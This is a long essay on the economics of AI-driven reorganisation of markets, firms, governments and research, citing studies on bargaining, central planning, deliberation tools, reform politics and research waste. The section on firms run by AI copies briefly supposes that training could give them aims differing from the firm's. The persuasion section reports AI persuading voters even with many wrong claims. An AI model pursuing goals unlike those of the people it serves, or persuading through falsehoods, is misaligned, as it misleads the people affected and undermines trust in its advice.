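Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply Coase's reasoning to such agents. Once given its user's preferences, an agent could search for partners, compare offers, negotiate, draft contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. It could also run many negotiations at once and start them much earlier than a person would bother to, for example by opening talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for summer 2027. This would make some deals worthwhile that are now too much trouble.

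Agents could also make better market designs practical. In a method called deferred acceptance, job seekers apply to their favourite employers, who provisionally keep the best applicants and reject the rest. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and the process repeats until everyone is either matched or out of choices. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. The method works badly if people list only a few options, and hardly anyone wants to rank thousands of jobs. An agent that had learned its user's tastes could produce the full ranking.

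In 1986, John Wallis and Douglass North tried to measure how much of the American economy consists of transacting. They counted industries such as finance, property and retail, along with managers, clerks, accountants and lawyers in other industries. They estimated that this sector grew from about a quarter of output in 1870 to about half in 1970.

That figure is a poor guide to the gain from reorganisation. If half of all resources went into transacting, and each unit of output needed a fixed amount of transacting, halving the cost of transacting would free enough resources to raise output by a third. But the sector also includes shop staff who stack shelves, and much of the saving would come from ordinary automation, such as software doing a clerk's job. The gain from reorganisation comes from deals that nobody makes today, which Wallis and North's estimate does not cover. The sector also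 grew while Americans were getting much richer, so a large transaction sector is not simply waste. As transactions get cheaper, people may specialise more and so make more transactions.

Early studies of AI in hiring are encouraging but limited. Shahidi and colleagues cite one in which job seekers did better when interviewed by an AI, and another in which algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates. But output does not rise if an applicant with AI help only takes a job that someone else would have done equally well. Applications that take little effort can also overwhelm employers and make it harder to find the right candidate. Firms may respond to better-informed customers by making prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to remove price differences between sellers, though many economists had expected it to.

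Platforms can reduce congestion by charging for access. The network company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents that visit them. Shahidi and colleagues do not analyse superintelligence, but some obstacles to bargaining would remain even if the agents were very intelligent.

Private information can prevent worthwhile trades. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can capture every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. The buyer gains by understating their valuation, and the seller by overstating theirs. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, the best possible procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least £25 higher than the seller's, which loses about 16% of the potential gains.

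A mediator might avoid that limit by being better informed, but not by being cleverer. For example, two firms could let an AI inspect their accounts and report only whether a deal would benefit both. This would help more when the accounts contain the relevant facts than when valuations depend on taste or future plans. Agents would also have reasons to keep secrets. Shahidi and colleagues expect that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices.

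Hold-outs are a separate obstacle. Suppose a railway needs 50 plots of land, each worth £1 million to its owner, and the builder can pay up to £80 million in total. A deal would create a surplus of £30 million, but each owner can block the line and so has a reason to demand a large share. If every owner insists on £2 million, the total is £100 million and nobody builds the railway. Every owner would still have a veto even if each side had a superintelligent negotiator. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when valuations are private and everyone must consent, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile shared project can fall towards zero as the group grows. Governments usually deal with hold-outs by removing the veto, through compulsory purchase or majority votes.

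### Gathering knowledge for a planner

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. In a market, the people who hold this knowledge can act on it, and everyone else can adjust by responding to prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why the price rose. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's argument as a case for decentralisation in general, since Hayek thought the main economic problem was adapting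 quickly to change.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think advanced AI weakens this argument in two ways. Cameras, sensors and language models can record know-how that once stayed in a worker's head, and a central system can process far more of it than any group of managers. They model a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. If a manager's know-how cannot be transferred, the manager should own the café, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to learn local tastes. Headquarters may be the better owner if the know-how can be transferred.

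The outcome depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value the manager could obtain without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

So if α is 0.2, a λ above 1.6 is enough. For N identical cafés, of which headquarters can process information about only K, the condition becomes

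λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a λ above about 6.0 is enough to make central ownership better if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough. Central ownership may still be better at lower values of λ. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that advanced AI would lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

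They find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to give away samples. From 1987 Walmart connected its stores by satellite, and managers at head office came to decide what each store stocked. In both cases headquarters mainly needed information about sales and stock, which is easy to record. Both companies also bought and sold at market prices, so their planning still relied on markets.

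Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that AI could also move knowledge from the centre outwards. People at headquarters hold much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, which is about marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge available to a café owner, she might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that moving knowledge outwards can favour decentralisation, but they expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot.

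Tacit knowledge is probably the hardest kind to gather. Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss can fully explain how the company does this, because the many small techniques involved are spread among its employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have built up similar tricks over four decades. Smith thinks American refiners could fit their plants with sensors and give workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. The plants would then try small improvements that AI suggested and keep those that worked.

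This would still require a lot of experimenting. Recordings of American workers would not contain the Chinese techniques, so the refiners would have to rediscover them or find others, and the chemical reactions would limit how fast they could do so. Workers might also hide knowledge that makes them hard to replace. If the approach succeeded, it would raise M most where firms differ widely in productivity. Smith notes that firms might then have less reason to innovate, because rivals could copy them sooner.

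Some critics of planning argue that gathering existing knowledge would not be enough, because prices and profits also give people a reason to discover things. The Cosmos Institute, in *AI won’t fix central planning*, gives the example of Sony's Walkman, a tape player that could not record. Sony's surveys had found no demand for such a product, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted it only once it existed. An entrepreneur who takes such a risk creates information that no planner could have collected beforehand. Human Progress, in *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets*, adds that incentives also affect the quality of the data. Factory managers who are rewarded for beating their targets have a reason to understate what their factories can produce, and a planner with a faster computer would still receive the same false figures.

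Sensors could expose some of these lies, but could not show what a manager would have invented with more to gain, so this argument applies even to a superintelligence. The Cosmos Institute's other main argument, that machines cannot match human judgement because people choose what data to record, depends more on the limits of current AI. The institute grants that cars now drive themselves well, although people long thought driving was a tacit skill that machines could not acquire. The AI company Thinking Machines has sided with Hayek, arguing that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as central planners, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026).

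Central use of AI might also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to shared knowledge when they learn about their own circumstances. If an AI agent gives them good enough advice, they put less effort into learning. Each person gains from the advice, but shared knowledge shrinks, as the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative explains. This result is theoretical, and a superintelligence that did its own research could replace some of the lost knowledge.

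Replacing markets therefore looks much riskier than improving the firms within them. A firm that plans badly loses money to its competitors, but an economy with a single plan would have no competitor to reveal that it was failing.

### Firms run by copies of one system

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the ability to copy AI workers may matter more than how clever each one is. A firm with one excellent AI engineer or manager could make thousands of copies, all with the same knowledge. Patel imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive overseeing every part of the company in far more detail than one person could.

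Copies could follow a leader's intentions more closely than human staff do. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in a passage quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute that a chief executive's order loses some fidelity at every level of management, whereas millions of agents could carry it out together. If each level passed on 90% of what mattered, 53% would remain after six levels. Copies would also have no careers to protect, though training might have given them aims that differed from the firm's.

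A firm could also spread good methods more easily. The Mumbai textile plants lost many of their new practices over time, but a copied manager would not forget them or leave for another job. A company that ran one plant well could copy its management team to all the others, which might recover some of the productivity lost to differences between its plants.

Patel thinks easier internal coordination would make firms larger, but he does not conclude that one firm would take over the whole economy. He thinks firms' plans would still need an outside test, which profit and loss provide in a market.

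AI systems do not yet show large gains from having many copies work together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single agent, and sometimes did worse. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI performed as well as teams without it. That suggests AI can replace some teamwork, but it does not show that a thousand copies can run a company.

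The loss of detail between managers and staff is not always harmful. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that junior officials often know more about local conditions than their superiors, so changing an order may improve the result. But junior officials may also deceive their superiors. China's central government, for example, has judged provincial officials partly by local GDP growth, which gave them a reason to manipulate the figures. If senior officials relied on AI-written assessments instead, junior officials could try to influence the documents the AI reads. A firm run entirely by copies of an AI would avoid some of these problems, but would still depend on information from suppliers, customers and human workers with their own interests.

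Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a manager makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If three equally good managers judged each case independently and decided by majority vote, they would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies that saw the same evidence and always made the same mistakes would still be wrong 10% of the time.

With forecasts, the benefit of extra copies depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If each forecast has an error variance of v, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

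v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of copies can only halve the variance, which two independent forecasters would also do.

A firm could ask a different company's model to check the work, but different models also share mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-authors compared hundreds of language models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is more than chance would produce. If most banks relied on similar systems, they might refuse the same good borrowers and buy the same bad assets.

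Rare, shared errors could cancel out much of the gain from better coordination. Suppose copies raised output by 10% in a normal year, but each year had a one-in-twenty chance of a shared mistake that halved output. Average output would then be only about 7% higher. A study that covered only a few normal years would overestimate M.

### Finding agreement

Many reforms fail because people disagree about the goals, and better information will not always help. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system, the Habermas Machine, could help small groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how fair discussion can lead to agreement.

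Participants in Britain each wrote an opinion on a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the top-ranked statements. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their comments to revise it.

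The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants chose the AI's statement over one by a human mediator 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and their views moved closer together after the discussion. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. An analysis of the text suggested that successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority view.

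A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, who might have done better. The groups also only had to agree with a paragraph, without having to pass a law, pay for it or accept a loss.

Later uses in real communities have reached more people but give weaker evidence about cause and effect. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky submitted about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. Most of the ideas received broad support. AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. But participants chose to take part, and there was no comparable group without the AI. The process used Polis, a tool the Taiwanese government had already adopted. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl says Polis shows people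 which clusters of opinion they belong to and what the clusters have in common, and he credits it with easing polarisation.

Systems like these can overlook unusual contributions. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at grouping common opinions but poor at picking out new and specific ones. One engineer's comment about a fault in a proposed bridge may matter more than a thousand comments about its colour. The Habermas Machine's treatment of minority views suggests that designers can reduce this problem in a small group, but finding one important comment among thousands is harder.

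People may also want incompatible things. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to divide resources between the armed forces and civilians. Better analysis could have shown what each group would give up under each option, but not which option was right. AI may therefore help most where people agree more than they realise, and less where a reform would leave some of them worse off.

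### What AI has changed in government so far

Governments have begun using AI to read consultation responses, process planning records and draft rules. They have published many forecasts of how much time this will save, but far fewer measurements of whether public services have improved.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from office work. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft's AI assistant. In 2025 it reported that, by their own estimates, they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. In a smaller trial of the same assistant at the Department for Business and Trade, staff also reported saving time, but the department found no robust evidence that productivity had improved. Saving time may not raise output, because a worker who finishes a report early may spend the extra time lengthening it or leave work early.

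In 2025 the British government also compared its Consult tool with human analysts on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool identified nearly the same themes as the analysts. This was a useful test of accuracy, but the claim that such tools could save officials 75,000 days of work a year was a forecast.

In planning, the government tested a tool called Extract, which turns old paper maps and records into digital data. It reported that Extract took about three minutes per record in trials with three councils, compared with one or two hours by hand. If those figures are right, Extract made this one task roughly 20 to 40 times faster. They do not show that councils decided applications faster or allowed more homes, which would be needed to recover output lost to building restrictions.

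The use of AI to draft laws is still mostly at the planning stage. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend legislation, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Faster drafting would bring little benefit if legislators and courts took as long as before, and it could do harm if officials had less time to find mistakes.

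The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) shows how this can go wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute writes that DOGE used language models for a variety of open-ended tasks, often very badly. ProPublica found that a tool for choosing which veterans' health contracts to cancel read only part of each document and sometimes treated contracts worth thousands of dollars as if they were worth millions. A more capable system would probably avoid that error, but officials would still have to decide which services were worth keeping.

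Governments could get much better evidence by introducing a tool in some offices before others. For example, if councils received Extract in a random order, researchers could compare how long applications took and how many homes builders completed between councils that had the tool and those still waiting for it.

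## What slows institutional reform

Governments often leave known improvements unused for decades, as in Fukuyama's example of city water systems. Economists mostly explain this by who would lose from a reform and whether those people can trust promises of compensation. A superintelligence could remove some of these obstacles, but a minister whose power depends on the existing system would still have reason to oppose a better one.

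### Rulers who fear losing power

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway and Britain had 9,797 km, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and the Russian empire 501 km. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses these figures to ask why a state would hold back a technology that already worked elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the people who block economic progress are mainly those who hold political power and fear that the change will take it away. They doubt the common view that the main obstacle is people who would lose money, such as a monopolist facing a new rival. Groups that stood to lose only money have rarely stopped a major economic change. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, tried and failed. A group strong enough to block a new technology could also usually let it in and tax the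 proceeds instead.

Their model has a ruler who also owns the old industry. Let T be the income from holding power, Π the profit from the old industry, R the tax the ruler could collect from the new one, and C the cost of blocking it. The ruler stays in power with probability q after blocking the new industry and with probability s after allowing it. Blocking pays if

q × T + Π − C > s × (T + R).

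With T = 100, Π = 10, R = 30, C = 5 and q = 0.9, blocking the new industry is worth 95 to the ruler. If the industry does not weaken the ruler's hold on power, s is also 0.9, and allowing it is worth 117. If s falls to 0.5, allowing it is worth only 65. The ruler would then block the industry unless it yielded more than 90 in tax, three times the 30 assumed here.

Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains the railways. They also offer an account, which they call speculative, of why the countries differed. British landowners expected to keep their influence through the House of Lords, and German landowners formed an alliance with industrialists, so neither group tried to stop industrialisation. The Russian and Habsburg elites feared that industry would bring political change. Russia's policy shifted only after defeat in the Crimean War showed that its backwardness had left it vulnerable. *Economic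 Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a later model in which elites are unlikely to block development if they face strong political competition or are very secure. They are more likely to block it when competition is limited but they could still lose power.

A tsar had good reason to fear the railways, so better analysis would not have changed his mind. A modern official may be in a similar position on a smaller scale. If developers try to please the head of a planning office because she can refuse permission, an AI system that applied clear rules in minutes would remove the source of her influence.

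### How a worthwhile reform can lose a vote

Voters can also reject a reform that would make most of them better off. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this can happen when people don't know whether they will gain.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, 40 in export industries and 60 in industries protected by tariffs. If the government removed the tariffs, each export worker would gain £20,000 over their career. Of the protected workers, 20 would move into exporting and also gain £20,000 each, while the other 40 would lose £20,000 each. The country would be £400,000 richer, and 60 of its 100 workers would be better off.

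But no protected worker knows which group they will be in. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining £20,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing the same amount, an expected loss of about £6,700. All 60 therefore vote against the reform, and it fails. A reform can fail this way even if everybody is rational, is not afraid of risk, and knows that most people would gain.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them later regret, but they can repeal it once they see how it affects them. If they reject a good reform, they don't find out how it would have affected them, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Fernandez and Rodrik call the result a bias towards the status quo. In a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), the economist Antonio Ciccone added that reforms may be easier to keep than to pass. Once a reform is in force, people move into the activities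 that gain from it and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it beforehand.

A superintelligence that could predict each worker's future would reverse the result in the tariff example. The 20 protected workers who stood to gain would join the 40 export workers, and the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But accurate forecasts can also defeat good reforms. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, converted to the same money, 30 people gain £30,000 each and 70 lose about £6,700 each. Ten of the winners know they will gain. The other 90 people each expect to gain about £1,500, so everyone votes in favour. With perfect forecasts, the 70 losers would reject the reform, even though it would make the country more than £400,000 richer.

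### Compensation needs an enforcer

The winners could solve this problem by paying the losers. In the tariff example, the 60 winners could promise each of the 40 losers £25,000 in instalments. This would cost each winner about £16,700 and leave them £3,300 ahead, while each loser would end up £5,000 ahead.

Once the tariffs were gone, though, the winners would be in the majority and could vote to stop the payments. A protected worker would expect to gain about £4,400 from the reform if the payments were certain, but to lose £6,700 without them. She should therefore vote for it only if she thinks the winners are more than 60% likely to keep their promise.

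A clever designer could reduce the need for trust. For example, the government could borrow money and pay all 60 protected workers £7,000 each before it removed the tariffs. That would slightly more than cover each worker's expected loss, and nobody would need to know in advance who would lose. Ignoring interest, repaying the loan would cost the 40 export workers £10,500 each, leaving them £9,500 better off. The lenders would now bear the risk of a broken promise. The 40 protected workers who turned out to be unlucky would still lose £13,000 each, but they would be too few to repeal the reform.

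Britain compensated slave owners upfront when it abolished slavery in most of its empire. Under the 1833 Act, the government paid them £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Paying those who can block a reform may get it through, but they are not necessarily the people who deserve the money.

It is harder to compensate people for losing political power than for losing income. A ruler who gave up power in return for a pension would depend on his successors to keep paying it, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block change because nobody can credibly promise such payments. A superintelligence might hold the money itself and release it when both sides had met their obligations. The parties would then have to trust whoever could change the system's instructions or, if nobody could, the system itself, which would have more power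 over the deal than most courts have.

### Persuasion on both sides

Some people oppose reforms because they misunderstand them, and AI is already good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a neutral chat about something else.

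The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

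The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims predicted each kind of persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

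These results suggest that AI would help a campaign against a good reform about as much as one in favour of it. A trade association could use AI to answer every voter who asks about a tariff, and could persuade them even if many of the answers were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

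Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A reform that takes three years to pass would therefore need continued persuasion, and outside a paid study few people would spend a quarter of an hour reading arguments about tariffs. A superintelligence might be much more persuasive than these systems, but it would still have to get people's attention. Better arguments would also do little to win over opponents who correctly expect to lose from a reform.

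### Imposed reform

A government that doesn't need consent can avoid many of these problems. Fernandez and Rodrik note that authoritarian governments imposed trade reform on unwilling businesses in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case, business later became the reform's strongest defender. A vote might have prevented these reforms, which are among the best-known successful liberalisations.

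Some statistical evidence also supports the idea that autocrats can start growth. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for periods when a country's growth rose sharply and stayed high for at least eight years. A political change towards autocracy was associated with a 10.8 percentage point increase in the probability of such a period beginning, compared with 2.9 points for a change towards democracy. This does not show that autocracy caused the growth, and it leaves out the autocrats' other effects. Chile's military government, for example, killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people.

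The same freedom from opposition lets a government persist with a disastrous policy. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government forced farmers into large communes, and local officials reported false harvests to please their superiors. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine. People who could see what was happening could not safely say so. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) also finds that authoritarian rule makes a sharp fall in growth more likely.

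Imposing reforms faster can mean taking longer to correct mistakes. Suppose a reform has a 20% chance of being a mistake. If it works, it adds 5% to output each year, and if it fails, it reduces output by 10% each year until someone reverses it. A government that imposes the reform at once but takes ten years to admit a mistake can expect to gain 60% of one year's output over 20 years. If winning consent takes five years, but critics get a mistake reversed within two, the expected gain is almost as large, at 56%.

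If a superintelligence reduced the chance of a mistake to 5%, the expected gains would be 90% for imposing the reform and about 70% for seeking consent. On output alone, better advice would strengthen the case for imposing reforms. But the calculation assumes that the adviser and the ruler want what is good for everyone else. Without elections, courts and a free press, the public would have little chance of finding out if they didn't, or of doing anything about it. The calculation also counts only output, so a reform that made the country richer by seizing a minority's land would count as a success.

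### How fast countries have changed

Hausmann and colleagues defined a growth acceleration as a rise of at least two percentage points in the growth of output per person, to at least 3.5% a year, lasting eight years. Output also had to pass its previous peak, which excluded recoveries from slumps. They found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, so a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any decade. On average, growth rose by 4.7 points, and after the eight years output was almost 40% higher than it would otherwise have been. If reform had caused all of that increase, the reform multiplier, M, would be about 1.4.

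Reform seldom seems to have triggered the growth accelerations. Economic liberalisation came before or alongside only 14.5% of them, and only 18.8% of liberalisations led to one. Reform did predict lasting accelerations, while favourable external events, such as a rise in export prices, tended to produce ones that faded. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 accelerations for a further ten years, and growth stayed above 2% in 37 of them. The dates of the accelerations depend partly on the data used. Of the 53 that they could check against World Bank figures, 40 also appeared there, though not always in the same year.

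Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since the 1950s in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. The table shows four of the best known, combining consecutive episodes for South Korea and China. The last two columns use the formula ln(M)/T from the first section to compare each country with an economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the world average.

| Country | Period | Average growth per person | Income multiplied by | Ratio to an economy growing at 2% | Points added to annual growth |
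|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9% | 7.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 8.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2% | 13.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

These long booms were exceptional. The median episode lasted nine years, only a year more than the minimum, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%. A country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade has tended to grow only one or two points faster in the next. Pritchett and Summers infer that lasting features of a country, such as the quality of its institutions, affect the level of income more than its long-run growth, which fits the view that most reorganisation has a level effect. Their method predicted that China's growth would fall from almost 10% a year to about 5% between 2013 and 2023. It was between 5% and 6%, according to official figures.

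The sample excludes the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union because the data did not go back far enough. The post-communist transition was one of the fastest large changes of institutions in history, and its results varied enormously. Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Its output fell for two years but had regained its 1989 level by about 1996, and it kept growing. Russia freed most prices in January 1992. By 1998 its output was around 40% lower than in 1990, and it did not recover until about 2007. Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. The figures overstate the loss of output, because some Soviet factories had been making things that nobody wanted, but this cannot explain the fall in life expectancy.

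The political scientist Joel Hellman argued in 1998 that the main opponents of further reform in these countries were often people who had gained from the first stage. Traders could buy oil at a controlled domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price, so they had a reason to keep the remaining controls. Such interests were weaker in Poland, and the prospect of joining the European Union gave its governments an outside reason to keep their promises. Both countries had foreign advisers and access to the same economic theory, so a lack of good designs probably doesn't explain why their results differed so much.

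This history gives a rough upper limit on how fast countries have caught up so far. None of the 28 episodes averaged as much as 10% a year, although Pritchett and Summers exclude Equatorial Guinea, a small country with an oil boom. At the about six points a year that China added, India could reach the middle estimate of M = 1.7 in about nine years. That would be very fast for institutional reform alone, because China's growth also came from heavy investment, more schooling and foreign technology.

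This record does not limit what a superintelligence could do, because human officials designed every one of these reforms and human workers built the factories. An AI that could train managers in weeks, or direct robots to build a port, might remove some of the delays. But we have no direct evidence of that, and the record includes little evidence about rich countries, which have less to copy. World growth of 30% a year would be more than three times as fast as growth in the best of these episodes, and would have to include the leading economies.

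### Regulation, and when to go slower

Political opposition could also hold back AI itself. Licensing rules might keep it out of law or teaching, and planning rules might delay the power stations it needs. Erdil and Besiroglu list how strongly regulators will respond to AI among the main uncertainties about explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) expresses doubt that growth could stay at 30% a year, and treats technology and institutions as the main causes of high living standards in the long run. It notes that migrants from poor countries close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive, which suggests that the same worker produces much more in a better-organised economy. If this also holds for AI workers, even millions of them might produce disappointingly little in a country with bad rules.

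One reply is that competition between states would weaken these limits. If one country allowed AI to raise its growth to 10% a year and a rival of the same size stayed at 3%, the first country's economy would be almost twice the size of its rival's after ten years and 3.7 times the size after twenty. Few governments would accept that, especially if the richer country could also build a stronger army. Russia's change of policy after the Crimean War is a precedent, although it took a military defeat.

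This pressure would be much weaker for the smaller gains that reorganisation might bring to a rich country. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes an economy only about 10% larger after a decade, and voters in a country that misses out may not notice the difference or may blame it on something else. Countries can also keep costly restrictions while their neighbours do not. By 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, yet Germany went on to close all its reactors. Governments can sometimes agree on common limits, which would be easier if only a few companies made the necessary computer chips. Competition can also remove rules that protect people as easily as rules that only protect incumbents.

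Going slower is sometimes better even for people who mainly want the benefits. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and producing 10 units of benefit a year, and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm a year. Introducing it at once has an expected value of 2 units a year, or 20 over ten years. If waiting a year would reveal whether it was safe, society could introduce it only if it was, and the expected value over the remaining nine years would be 72. Waiting is better here only if the technology can't be withdrawn once it is introduced. If society could try it for a year and withdraw it if it proved harmful, starting at once would be worth 74. A company that received all the benefits and suffered none of the harm would start at once even if the technology were irreversible, because it would expect 80 units instead of 72.

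Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a more general version of this problem. In their model, people learn about an irreversible technology both by using it more and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may also care less about harm to others or receive more of the benefit. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on the company's scale, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives to match the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well, because even a company keener to expand than the regulator has seen a reason to wait. Among policies with this worst-case guarantee, the adjustable cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a limited number of possible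 scales. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay can give governments time to build institutions that reduce the harm.

The result is theoretical and assumes a single regulator that shares society's aims and can enforce its cap. It doesn't include an estimate of how much a cap would reduce growth, and a rival state could undermine one by refusing to adopt it. The same reasoning applies to reforms a superintelligence might propose. A government can try a new parking charge for a year and drop it if it fails, so it loses little by moving quickly. Selling a state oil company is much harder to undo, as Russia discovered, so a government would have reason to wait longer even if the superintelligence were usually right.

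## How much better research could be organised

The research multiplier, m, is harder to estimate than the reform multiplier because discoveries have no common unit of value. Economists can compare a shoe factory with a steelworks by valuing what each produces at market prices. People who study science count proxies instead, such as trials that a doctor could use or papers that other scientists often cite. They have found large losses from unreliable results, funding rules, the choice of problems and the way crowded fields treat new ideas. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology.

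### Unusable and unreliable results

A medical study helps patients only if it is well designed, its results are published and the report is detailed enough for others to use. In *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, Chalmers and Glasziou (2009) estimated that about half of research fails at each of these stages, so more than 85% is wasted. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016) later explained the calculation in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?* Of 100 projects, 50 have their results published, 25 of those have usable reports, and 12 or 13 of those 25 also have no serious design flaws.

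If reform made all 100 projects usable, m would be 8. That is far too high, partly because the calculation assumes that badly designed studies are as likely to be published as well-designed ones. If the 25 studies published with usable reports were all well designed, 25 of the 100 projects would already be usable, and the gain could be at most fourfold. The evidence also comes mainly from clinical trials, which make up only 2–3% of biomedical studies, according to The BMJ (2017). Flawed studies are seldom worthless, either. The statistician Adrian Barnett points out in *90% of scientific research is crap* (2025) that bad research ranges from fraud to studies that merely did not go to plan.

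Glasziou and Chalmers's figures suggest that publishing lost trials and repairing poor reports would recover 43% of the waste in research. Half of the rescued studies would still have design flaws, so the number of usable studies would rise from 12.5 to 50 in every 100. Glasziou and Chalmers themselves think these fixes might recover up to 75% of the waste, for a few percent of the research budget.

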